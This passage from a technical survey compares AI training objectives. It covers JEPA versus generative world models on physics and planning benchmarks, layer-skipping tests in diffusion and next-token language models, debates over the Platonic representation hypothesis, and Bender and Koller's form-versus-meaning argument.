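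| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos 4B | Codes from an autoencoder | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| V-JEPA | Learned representations | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representations | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

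V-JEPA's large advantage on the original test almost disappears on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2 has the highest score, but on the held-out set it is only 0.3 points ahead of Gemini and three points ahead of VideoMAEv2. That set has 344 videos, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. On the main set, Bordes and colleagues also report each model's best result from about a dozen settings. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show how well the newest systems would do.

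Cosmos is the most informative comparison on the original IntPhys, where it scored almost as high as V-JEPA 2. It is a video generator that predicts the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. Much of V-JEPA's success may therefore come from predicting something more compact than pixels, even if the compact code still has to contain the details of the picture. But Cosmos also differs from VideoMAEv2 in its data and training, so this is only a suggestion.

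Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, came closest to comparing the objectives on equal data. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and compared it with an existing VideoMAE model trained on the same dataset. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA scored 50% and VideoMAE 53%.

Both models score near chance on IntPhys 2, so their results can't show which one learned more or that the objective makes no difference. The original IntPhys might separate them, since Garrido and colleagues' model did well on it after training on only 128 hours of distinct video. Su and colleagues measured V-JEPA 2 at 52% on IntPhys 2, more than five points below the figure in Bordes and colleagues' main results. This gap between two measurements of the same model is larger than most of the differences between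 models.

### Planning with predicted representations

A world model should also help a machine decide what to do. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained an additional predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot's actions. Robot arms in two laboratories then used it to pick up and place objects, although none of the training data came from those laboratories. V-JEPA 2 did better than a version of Cosmos adapted to robots, and planned much faster. This is good evidence that representation prediction can be useful for control, but the two systems differed in much more than their objective.

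Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a much smaller system, with 15 million parameters, from scratch. LeCun is one of the authors. The model's encoder turns each video frame into a vector $z_t$, and its predictor estimates the next vector from the recent ones and the action taken. The loss is

$$\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The second term prevents collapse. It projects the vectors in a batch, $Z$, onto random directions and penalises any distribution that doesn't look like a bell curve. If all the vectors were the same, they would form a single spike, so the penalty would be high. Earlier JEPAs relied on less direct safeguards, such as the stop-gradient. Balestriero and LeCun introduced the new penalty in *LeJEPA* (2025), where they compare designing the earlier safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole", because a model can often satisfy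 them and still have degenerate representations.

To plan, LeWorldModel encodes the current view and an image of the goal as vectors. It uses its predictor to simulate many action sequences, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal's vector, and searches for better ones near them. After carrying out the first few actions, it encodes the new view and plans again.

Maes and colleagues compared it with two other JEPA-based planners. PLDM also learns from scratch, but with a seven-term loss, while DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, that was pretrained on about 124 million images.

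| Task | Result for LeWorldModel |
|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block into position) | Better than both; success rate 18% higher than PLDM's |
| Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm) | Better than both |
| OGBench-Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | Slightly worse than DINO-WM |
| Two-Room (moving between two rooms) | Worse than both |

It also planned up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. But it did badly on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that so little varies there that the vectors cannot easily form a high-dimensional bell curve. If so, the safeguard against collapse can distort what a model learns.

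In a test of surprise, LeWorldModel reacted strongly when objects jumped to a new place, but not significantly when they changed colour. Ignoring colour is efficient for pushing blocks, but it would be a serious flaw when sorting them by colour. LeCun's argument therefore needs the premise that the encoder keeps the information a task requires.

These experiments compare different ways of training a JEPA, not JEPAs with generative models. LeWorldModel also resembles a next-token model more than one would expect from the debate. It is trained with teacher forcing to predict one frame ahead. Its errors build up when it predicts many steps from its own output, as LeCun says happens with language models, and its planning is still limited to short horizons.

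### Changing only the encoder

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained the same kind of predictor on top of several frozen image encoders and used each combination to plan. The encoders include MAE, which learned by reconstructing pixels, and DINOv2, which did not. The first three columns give success rates, and the last two give distances from the goal, where lower is better.

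| Encoder | PointMaze (%) | Push-T (%) | Wall (%) | Rope | Granular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, base size | 88 | 72 | 56 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| DINOv2, base size | 72 | 88 | 82 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2, small | 100 | 90 | 90 | 1.24 | 0.50 |

At equal size, DINOv2 was better on three tasks and MAE on two. MAE's clearest win was on Granular, where the model has to arrange loose particles. Fine detail is part of the goal there, so under Van Assel and colleagues' theory, reconstruction should be more likely to do well. The maze result is harder to interpret, because changing only the size of DINOv2 moved the success rate by 28 points. The encoders were also trained on different data. Every system predicted representations, including those based on MAE, so the experiment tests how the representations were learned, not whether to predict them.

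### Perceiving and anticipating

V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model, shows that a good representation doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Human-JEPA*, Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026) froze the model and trained small networks to read information from its output. V-JEPA 2.1 located people's joints more accurately than Sapiens2, an image model with 2.7 times as many parameters, trained partly by reconstruction (0.614 against 0.591). It was worse at labelling the parts of a person in an image (0.748 against 0.767).

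Surprisingly, using V-JEPA 2.1's own predictor, the part most like a world model, lowered accuracy in anticipating people's next actions by 3.0 points. Wei and colleagues trained the model further with a different mask, which hid only the second half of each video, and the predictor no longer lowered accuracy. They argue that with the usual masks, a network can often fill a hidden block by copying its surroundings from other moments in the video.

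This qualifies Garrido and colleagues' finding that the choice of mask matters little. The choice may matter little for noticing that a ball has vanished but a lot for predicting what a person will do. Both objectives in this case were forms of representation prediction.

### Generative world models

The strongest evidence against LeCun's position is that generative world models also work. Maes and colleagues describe how systems such as Dreamer 4 can simulate games, and how agents can learn to play inside the simulation. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Genie, also from Google DeepMind, generates new environments that a user can act in.

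A model can therefore learn to generate what comes next and still be useful for control, so the unpredictable detail is at most a disadvantage, though it is unclear how large. Maes and colleagues did not compare LeWorldModel with Dreamer or Genie, and Dreamer, unlike LeWorldModel, learns from rewards. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same recordings, rewards and computation, then compare how well agents using them act.

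Video generators often make physical mistakes. Garrido and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and early 2025 which found that the generators of the time modeled physics incompletely, though generators have changed a lot since then. Judging models by their visible mistakes is also one-sided, because a JEPA produces no video and might predict a ball's path wrongly without anyone noticing. A generator, meanwhile, might draw the ball badly but predict its path correctly.

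### What carries over to text

None of these experiments compares representation prediction with next-token prediction on the same data. The pixel-predicting models fill in hidden patches, normally with a loss that rewards predicting the average of the possible answers. A token loss doesn't reward averaging, so the failure of pixel prediction is weak evidence against token prediction.

The theory gives a reason to expect smaller gains on text. Representation prediction helps most when irrelevant variation is large, and words already leave out much of the detail that a video contains. This fits JEPA's poor results in Dinh and Vo's text experiments.

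The physics tests also cannot show that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world. V-JEPA learned object permanence without any language, but a language model might have learned from text that a ball behind a screen still exists and fail the test because its visual system lost track of the ball. Describing the same scenes in words would help determine whether the model lacks this knowledge or failed to track the ball.

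## Whether different objectives produce the same internal representations

The video experiments mostly compared objectives by what the trained models could do, but objectives might also produce different internal representations even when models score equally on benchmarks. Representations are harder to compare than abilities because two networks share no coordinates. The fortieth number in one network's vector doesn't correspond to the fortieth in another's, and the vectors may differ in length.

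### Three measures of similarity

Consecutive layers of one network do share coordinates, since each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the vectors before and after a layer:

$$\cos(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})=\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|h_{\ell+1}\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer that turns (3, 4) into (3, 5) scores 0.995, so it has hardly changed the vector's direction.

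To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and ask whether they arrange those inputs alike. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this with numerical similarities. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' vectors, one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. Then $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ are tables of the similarity between every pair of inputs, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}.$$

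The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's vectors, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change it.

For each input, nearest-neighbour overlap takes the $k$ closest other inputs in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. It does not measure how far away those inputs are.

| Word | Position in A | Nearest two in A | Position in B | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
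| cat | 0 | dog, wolf | 30 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| dog | 1 | cat, wolf | 20 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 3 | dog, cat | 0 | dog, cat | 2 |
| car | 10 | bus, wolf | 75 | bus, cat | 1 |
| bus | 12 | car, wolf | 70 | car, cat | 1 |

The two networks share eight of ten neighbours, an overlap of 0.8. Random lists would share half on average, because each word has only four possible neighbours. The CKA of the same two arrangements is 0.71. For points on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between their positions in the two arrangements.

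### Skipping layers

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity between consecutive layers in LLaDA, the next-token model Qwen2.5 7B, and Dream 7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights. In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 for about the first 13 layers and then falls, with the lowest values near the output. Qwen2.5 has no such plateau, and neither does Dream, whose profile closely follows Qwen2.5's despite its diffusion training.

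The vectors of neighbouring tokens show the same division. They are very similar in the first half of LLaDA's layers, while in Qwen2.5 and Dream they change markedly from one token to the next at every depth. The long runs of identical mask tokens that a diffusion model reads while generating text don't alone explain the similarity in LLaDA, because Dream reads them too.

A layer with high cosine similarity to the one before it may still be useful, since a small change of direction could matter a great deal. To test this, Goel and colleagues removed layers from the finished models and passed the vector straight through. They chose the layers most similar to their predecessors, but never two in a row. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept, on GSM8K and on average over GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP.

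| Model | GSM8K, 2 skipped (%) | 4 skipped (%) | 6 skipped (%) | Four tests, 2 skipped (%) | 4 skipped (%) | 6 skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | 95 | 94 | 94 | 102 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 82 | 42 | 6 | 85 | 43 | 5 |
| Dream Instruct | 91 | 18 | 4 | 85 | 29 | 4 |
| Dream base | 101 | 68 | 22 | 78 | 65 | 17 |

LLaDA kept nearly all of its ability without six of its 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 lost more than half of its ability without four of its 28, a smaller share of its network.

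LLaDA can do without any one of these early layers, but they still contribute to its performance. When Goel and colleagues removed eight layers and allowed them to be adjacent, LLaDA kept only 40% of its GSM8K score, compared with 94% when the removed layers were spread out. Removing six layers at random left it with 77% on GSM8K and 36% on HumanEval.

Dream is the most useful control because it reads in both directions and fills in masks, as LLaDA does, but started from next-token prediction. It breaks down much as Qwen2.5 does when layers are removed, so bidirectional attention and masked input are not enough to give such a network LLaDA's tolerance. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training partly restructured Dream, because Dream's base model declined more slowly than Qwen2.5 Instruct. Comparing the two instruction-trained models is fairer, and in that comparison Dream did worse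 than Qwen2.5 with four layers missing. The gap between Dream's two versions, 65% against 29%, also shows that training after pretraining can change this tolerance a great deal.

It is less certain that the objective explains the contrast between LLaDA and Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 answered only 62% of GSM8K problems correctly with all its layers in place, although Nie, Min and colleagues list 91.6% for the same model. The test conditions evidently lowered its score and may have made it look more fragile than it is. The two models were also trained on different text, and Qwen2.5 on nearly eight times as much. A network trained on less text might make less use of its depth.

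LLaDA was the only native diffusion model in the study, and Goel and colleagues knew of no other of comparable size. iLLaDA had far more training than LLaDA. If its early layers are just as dispensable, a lack of training would be a much less likely explanation.

### What conversion reuses

Dream resembles the next-token model it was converted from, which suggests that diffusion models can use representations learned through next-token prediction. Converting models such as Gemma 4 takes little compute, which also suggests this.

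Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, tested the idea directly with a method called REPR-ALIGN. They made two copies of a Qwen3 next-token model and froze one. The other copy switched to bidirectional attention and learned to fill in masked tokens, with an added loss that kept its vectors close to the frozen copy's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda\cdot\text{average over layers and positions of }\big(1-\cos(h^{\text{diffusion}},h^{\text{frozen}})\big).$$

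The frozen copy read the intact text from left to right, while the copy in training read the masked version. The aligned models and the baseline started from the same next-token parameters and trained on code for 200,000 steps. The added loss raised the share of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts from 24.9% to 31.0% at 0.6 billion parameters, and from 31.1% to 40.5% at 1.7 billion.

If next-token representations were badly suited to diffusion, holding a diffusion model close to them should have made it worse. The gains are therefore good evidence that one set of representations can serve both objectives. Peng and colleagues also found that they could freeze the next-token model's embeddings and feed-forward blocks without losing quality, so only the rest of the network had to adapt to diffusion.

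The reason for the gains is less clear. At a masked position, the frozen copy receives the true token and the copy being trained does not, so the added loss trains the model to predict the representation of hidden data. This closely resembles a JEPA, with a fixed target that cannot collapse. Some of the benefit may come from this extra supervision, as in the NextLat experiments, rather than from preserving what the model had already learned.

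The experiment by Peng and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that linguistic representations are "universal regardless of generation order". The two models were alike because they began with the same parameters and because the loss penalised any difference. The experiment did not test whether a diffusion model would arrive at similar representations without the shared starting parameters or the penalty, and LLaDA's layer profile gives some reason to doubt that it would.

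### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument that different objectives would produce the same representations comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They propose that networks with different objectives, training data and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and a good enough learner of either should recover the reality behind them.

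"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks leaves fewer options. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions. Finally, if two objectives have similar ideal solutions, larger networks should get closer to both.

The last reason applies well to text, since next-token prediction and masked diffusion have the same ideal distribution, but two networks can make the same predictions using different representations. For example, a network could store one feature at ten times the usual scale and have its output layer divide it by ten. Its predicted probabilities would stay the same, but the distances between the representations of different inputs would change, and perhaps their nearest neighbours would too. Only something else in training, such as a preference for simple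 solutions or small parameters, could rule this out.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show how much regularisation can matter in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses data and rebuilds it. Without regularisation, pairs of training runs never met the paper's standard for agreement on distances, however much data they had. With weight decay, a form of regularisation, they agreed reliably once the sample was large enough. The objective of rebuilding the data was the same in both cases, so a shared objective does not guarantee a shared geometry.

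Huh and colleagues also offer a proof, for contrastive learning. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the inner product of two vectors is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If "thunder" and "lightning" each appear in 1% of passages, and together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, and the natural log of that ratio is about 3.9. If every event in the world produced exactly one caption and one picture, the captions and pictures would have the same co-occurrence statistics, so ideal learners trained on either would arrive at the same inner products between representations.

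The proof depends on that one-to-one match, which Huh and colleagues point out does not always hold. For example, words may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also applies only to a family of contrastive learners, and none of the main objectives for language models belongs to that family.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various objectives, architectures and training data, and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models' representations of Wikipedia captions with vision models' representations of the matching pictures. Language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether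 that counts as strong agreement.

### Chance, scale and distance

An overlap of 0.16 is well above the 0.01 or so expected from unrelated networks, given 1,024 caption–picture pairs and ten neighbours each. Chance scores are much higher for CKA. According to a formula that Shi and colleagues give, the expected CKA for randomly paired inputs is the geometric mean of the two networks' effective dimensions, divided by one less than the number of inputs. Two representations that each use 100 dimensions would score about 0.1 by chance on 1,024 inputs, and wider networks would usually score more.

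Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this had distorted the evidence. Larger language models tend to be wider, which raises the floor. They are also deeper, and studies usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper model gets more chances at a lucky score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each picture went with an unrelated caption, recomputed the best match, and repeated this many times. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the results, the calibrated score is

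$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

In an invented example, a small model with a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20 gets 0.125, while a larger model with a score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30 gets 0.07, so the smaller model now ranks higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models become more capable, their representations become more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but not in overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

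Three replies followed within the year. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that comparing ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, and both models will find it. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models was still 0.35 to 0.62. The cross-modal overlap stayed stable only when they increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection.

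Koepke and colleagues also extended the test to 55 language models. The original trend was that stronger language models agreed more closely with vision models. Recent language models did not continue this trend when strength was measured by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the contrast between local and global similarity. The neighbour measure depends only on which inputs are grouped together, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are, so the two measures differ in whether they count distances as well as in whether they are local or global. The paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input. Overlap between the trees rose with model size, as overlap between neighbours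 did. Both scores dropped quickly when shared links received less credit the more their lengths differed between models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts the credit to 39%, both measures kept less than two-fifths of their value.

Shi and colleagues then re-examined all of these results. About 88% of the links shared between trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure adds little evidence of global agreement. Their criticism of Gröger and colleagues' calibration is more serious. The calibration sets the threshold for the best match using the layer with the highest chance level, and in some model families that threshold grows as fast as the score. Across three sizes of LLaMA, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its sign in all four families they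 tested. The loss of the global trend may therefore come from the calibration method, and global convergence remains an open question.

The neighbour trend also depends on how the vectors are prepared. At middle depth in the BLOOMZ family, the correlation with model size was 0.84 with Huh and colleagues' method, which clips extreme values, and −0.92 with plain normalisation.

The best-supported finding is that language and vision models agree on coarse groupings well above chance, but much less on fine distinctions or exact distances. The language models in Gröger and colleagues' experiment came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which all learn by next-token prediction. Their agreement with vision models shows that very different training can lead to similar groupings, but not whether two objectives applied to the same text would.

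### Studies that compare objectives

Vision models are trained with a wider variety of objectives. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, used CKA to compare the representations of 64 vision models on 23 sets of images, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one set were also relatively similar on another. This consistency depended strongly on the objective, and little on architecture or size. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. The models also tended to cluster by objective.

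If capable models had already converged regardless of objective, such clusters should be faint. But this study did not vary the objective alone either, and Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that objective, data, architecture and size are often correlated across existing models. Consistency also does not imply similarity, since two models can be consistently different.

In an early study of text models, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared left-to-right prediction, masked prediction and translation. Changing the objective altered the representations far more than changing the random starting parameters did. Masked and translation models were closer to each other than to the left-to-right models, perhaps because both use context from the whole sentence. Some of the apparent effect of the objective may therefore come from the visible context, as in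 the studies of language understanding.

Touchent and de la Clergerie controlled more variables in their biomedical experiments, and also used CKA to see which layers each objective changed. Both objectives changed the middle and upper layers heavily, but only next-token prediction made large changes in the lowest eight, where the difference exceeded the variation between random seeds. This fits the finding that LLaDA's early layers are dispensable. In both cases, next-token prediction seems to make more use of the lower layers than masked prediction does. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

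A proof by Shi and colleagues shows how objectives could change distances and leave neighbours alone. They analyse two contrastive losses, InfoNCE and a spectral loss, in a small artificial world where each has a single best solution. If the first places two items at squared distance $D$, the second places them at

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is a temperature. With $t=0.5$, distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order never changes, so the two learners agree on every nearest neighbour, but no change of scale makes their geometries match.

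Even here, the two learners needed billions of examples to agree. They disagreed about the order of distances among eight test items in all 96 pairs of runs with up to 270 million examples, and agreed in 94 of 96 with 17 billion. The proof also does not seem to describe large pretrained networks. Shi and colleagues tried to map vision models' distances onto language models' distances, and found that allowing any order-preserving curve explained almost no more than a straight line did. Those models also differ in the order of their distances.

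### Different layers, shared neighbours

LLaDA's unusual layers do not contradict the evidence for shared neighbourhoods. The similarity of consecutive layers measures how much a network's representation changes from one layer to the next, while neighbour overlap measures whether two networks place the same inputs close together. One network might move "cat" towards "dog" a little at each of 30 layers, while another barely moves either for 15 layers and then brings them together over the next few. Their layer profiles would differ, but the neighbours at the end could be identical. Studies that report only the best-matching pair of layers would miss this difference, since the match could come from layer 10 in one network and layer 25 in the other.

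Goel and colleagues did not measure how much the neighbours in LLaDA and Qwen2.5 overlap, so the two results are compatible, but no one has yet shown that both hold for the same pair of models. A direct test would be to train a diffusion model and a next-token model on the same text, several times each, and compare the overlap between objectives with the overlap between seeds. Overlap between seeds can be high and stable. Shi and colleagues found that it stayed almost the same for copies of a small next-token model as the collection grew from the captions of 256 images to those of 16,384, while overlap between vision and language models fell to about a tenth.

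Raw CKA would be a poor choice for this test. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between randomly initialised ones. The chance inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe probably explains part of the 0.864. But even an untrained network gives similar vectors to similar texts, and shuffling the inputs cannot correct for that, because it destroys both learned and unlearned similarity.

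In stitching, researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a simple learned map and check whether the combined network still works. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which vision networks trained with labelled data could be stitched to ones trained without it. If a next-token model's upper layers could work from a native diffusion model's lower layers, that would be stronger evidence of a common representation than any similarity score.

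Networks could share neighbourhoods and still use them differently. For example, a neighbour score would not show whether a model stores a fact in one direction or in both. Usama and Chang's 16 models, all from next-token families, had an average CKA of 0.875 in the layers before they settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. A simple classifier trained to detect one model's correct answers from its vectors also worked slightly better than guessing on the other models, but erasing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. Models with the same objective can thus share information that has little effect on their output.

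## Whether the form-versus-meaning argument depends on the objective

Even if two models trained on different objectives had identical internal representations, a sceptic could still deny that either understands language. The best-known argument for this view is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (2020). Its premises differ from those of the complaint that language models only predict the next word, though the two are easy to confuse.

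### The octopus

Bender and Koller's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

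They illustrate it with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can keep up small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't follow them because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It can only send something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

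Bender and Koller claim that the octopus has not learned meaning, and that this will sooner or later show in what it writes. The second claim looks weaker now than when they made it. When they asked GPT-2 the bear question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, asked whether an octopus that had tapped the transatlantic internet cable for 20 years would really have nothing creative to suggest. Today's assistants answer such questions easily, but they are a poor test of what form alone can teach, because developers have also trained them on human feedback and often on images. The first claim doesn't depend on the octopus failing. In Bender and Koller's view, even a convincing reply would have meaning only because A assumes that a person with intentions wrote it.

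Premise 2 is the only premise about how models learn, and it concerns the training data. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, whether it does so "sequentially or not". One of their main examples is BERT, which fills in masked words. They object to language modelling "because it only uses form as training data", and this applies equally to GPT and to a masked diffusion model like LLaDA.

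A JEPA trained only on text doesn't quite fit Bender and Koller's definition, because it predicts vectors rather than strings. But its encoder computes those vectors from text, so premise 2 still holds. Bender and Koller deny that a network's internal representations amount to meanings. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) disagree with much of their argument but similarly argue that connecting vectors to other vectors doesn't explain how any of them came to be about something in the world.

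### Changing the data or changing the objective

LeCun's case against language models combines a complaint about their data with a complaint about their objective. The table separates the two.

| Training data | Predicts the data itself | Predicts a representation of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT, BERT, LLaDA | data2vec trained on text, Dinh and Vo's text JEPA |
| Video | VideoMAEv2 | V-JEPA |

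The objective varies across each row, and the data varies down each column. Comparing V-JEPA with a language model changes both, whereas comparing it with a pixel predictor trained on the same video changes only the objective. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to keep the objective and replace text with video.

Changing only the data, from text to video, would still not satisfy Bender and Koller. In another of their thought experiments, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It is then shown a picture and asked how many of the dogs in it are jumping. They think it would fail, and they allow the training task for the photographs to be "anything", so training the model to predict the photographs' representations would not affect their argument. Unlike a language model, V-JEPA has learned from pictures of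 dogs but has never encountered the word "dog". Bender and Koller think a model might learn meaning from data that links words to things or to speakers' intentions, such as captioned images or dialogues that record whether the listener understood. A model could learn from such data with any of the objectives in the table.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a thought experiment that changes the training data but keeps the objective of predicting the next item in a sequence. Brain implants record everything that millions of people see, hear, say and do over their lives. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before. Its words would be closely linked to sights and movements, unlike those of a language model. They point out that this network would still have no direct contact with the world, only with records of other people's contact. They conclude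 that the difference between text and sensory recordings is one of degree, in how much information about the world each carries.

### Recovering entailment from probabilities

One reply to Bender and Koller is that form carries more information about meaning than they think, because people choose what to write partly by what is true and worth saying. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a version of this for entailment, where one sentence can't be true unless another is.

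Their simplest case assumes speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and a speaker who knows which can say "John has a cat", say "John has two cats" or stop. If he has one cat, the speaker has two options, and if he has two, three. The probabilities of the possible pairs are then:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
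|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | John has two cats | 1/18 |
| John has two cats | John has a cat | 1/18 |
| John has a cat | John has a cat | 13/72 |
| John has a cat | John has two cats | 1/18 |

After "John has two cats", the speaker is as likely to add "John has a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because both are true whenever the first is. After "John has a cat", the probability of adding "John has two cats" differs from the probability of repeating "John has a cat". The theorem is that a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when $p(xy)=p(xx)$. Anyone who knew the probabilities of the texts could therefore work out which sentences entail which without knowing what a cat is.

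Real speakers also try to be informative and brief. For speakers who balance the two, Merrill and colleagues prove that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" means that the text stops there. In other words, saying $y$ after $x$ is as redundant as saying $y$ twice.

This reply does depend on the objective, because it needs a joint distribution over texts. An ideal next-token model and an ideal masked diffusion model learn the same joint distribution. A JEPA assigns no probabilities to text, so the proof doesn't apply to it. A JEPA might still represent entailment in some other way, but switching to one, as LeCun recommends, would remove this argument that the model has learned something about meaning.

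The proof also assumes an ideal model, and real models may fall well short of that. The formula uses $p(yy)$, the probability of writing the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do that, so a model can get this probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss. Counting sentences in a corpus instead isn't practical, because it would take too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment this way would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones.

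Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the formula on real next-token models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Their score, the difference between the logarithms of the formula's two sides, distinguished entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance on several standard datasets, and models that predicted text better generally did better on these. But according to the theory, the score should be close to zero for entailed sentences and higher for others, whereas in practice the entailed sentences had the higher scores.

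The researchers suspected that people repeat themselves more than the theory assumes, for instance when they sum up or explain. They searched six kinds of text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them, and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% did. By a conservative estimate, the theory predicts less than 0.01%. The result is decent evidence that next-token models learn something about entailment, but the theorem does not explain how, because one of its assumptions about speakers is wrong.

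That study did not include a diffusion model. Testing one would show whether the same signal appears under another objective, but the score might be hard to measure. If the order of revealing tokens mattered as much as in Yao's tests, it could shift the log-probability of two ten-token sentences by nearly ten nats, which could obscure the score unless the errors in its four terms cancelled.

A more basic limitation is that entailment relates sentences to other sentences. Someone could know that having two cats entails having a cat and still be unable to pick out a cat. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation to something outside language, so they could accept every theorem here and keep their conclusion.

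### A proof of what assertions cannot teach

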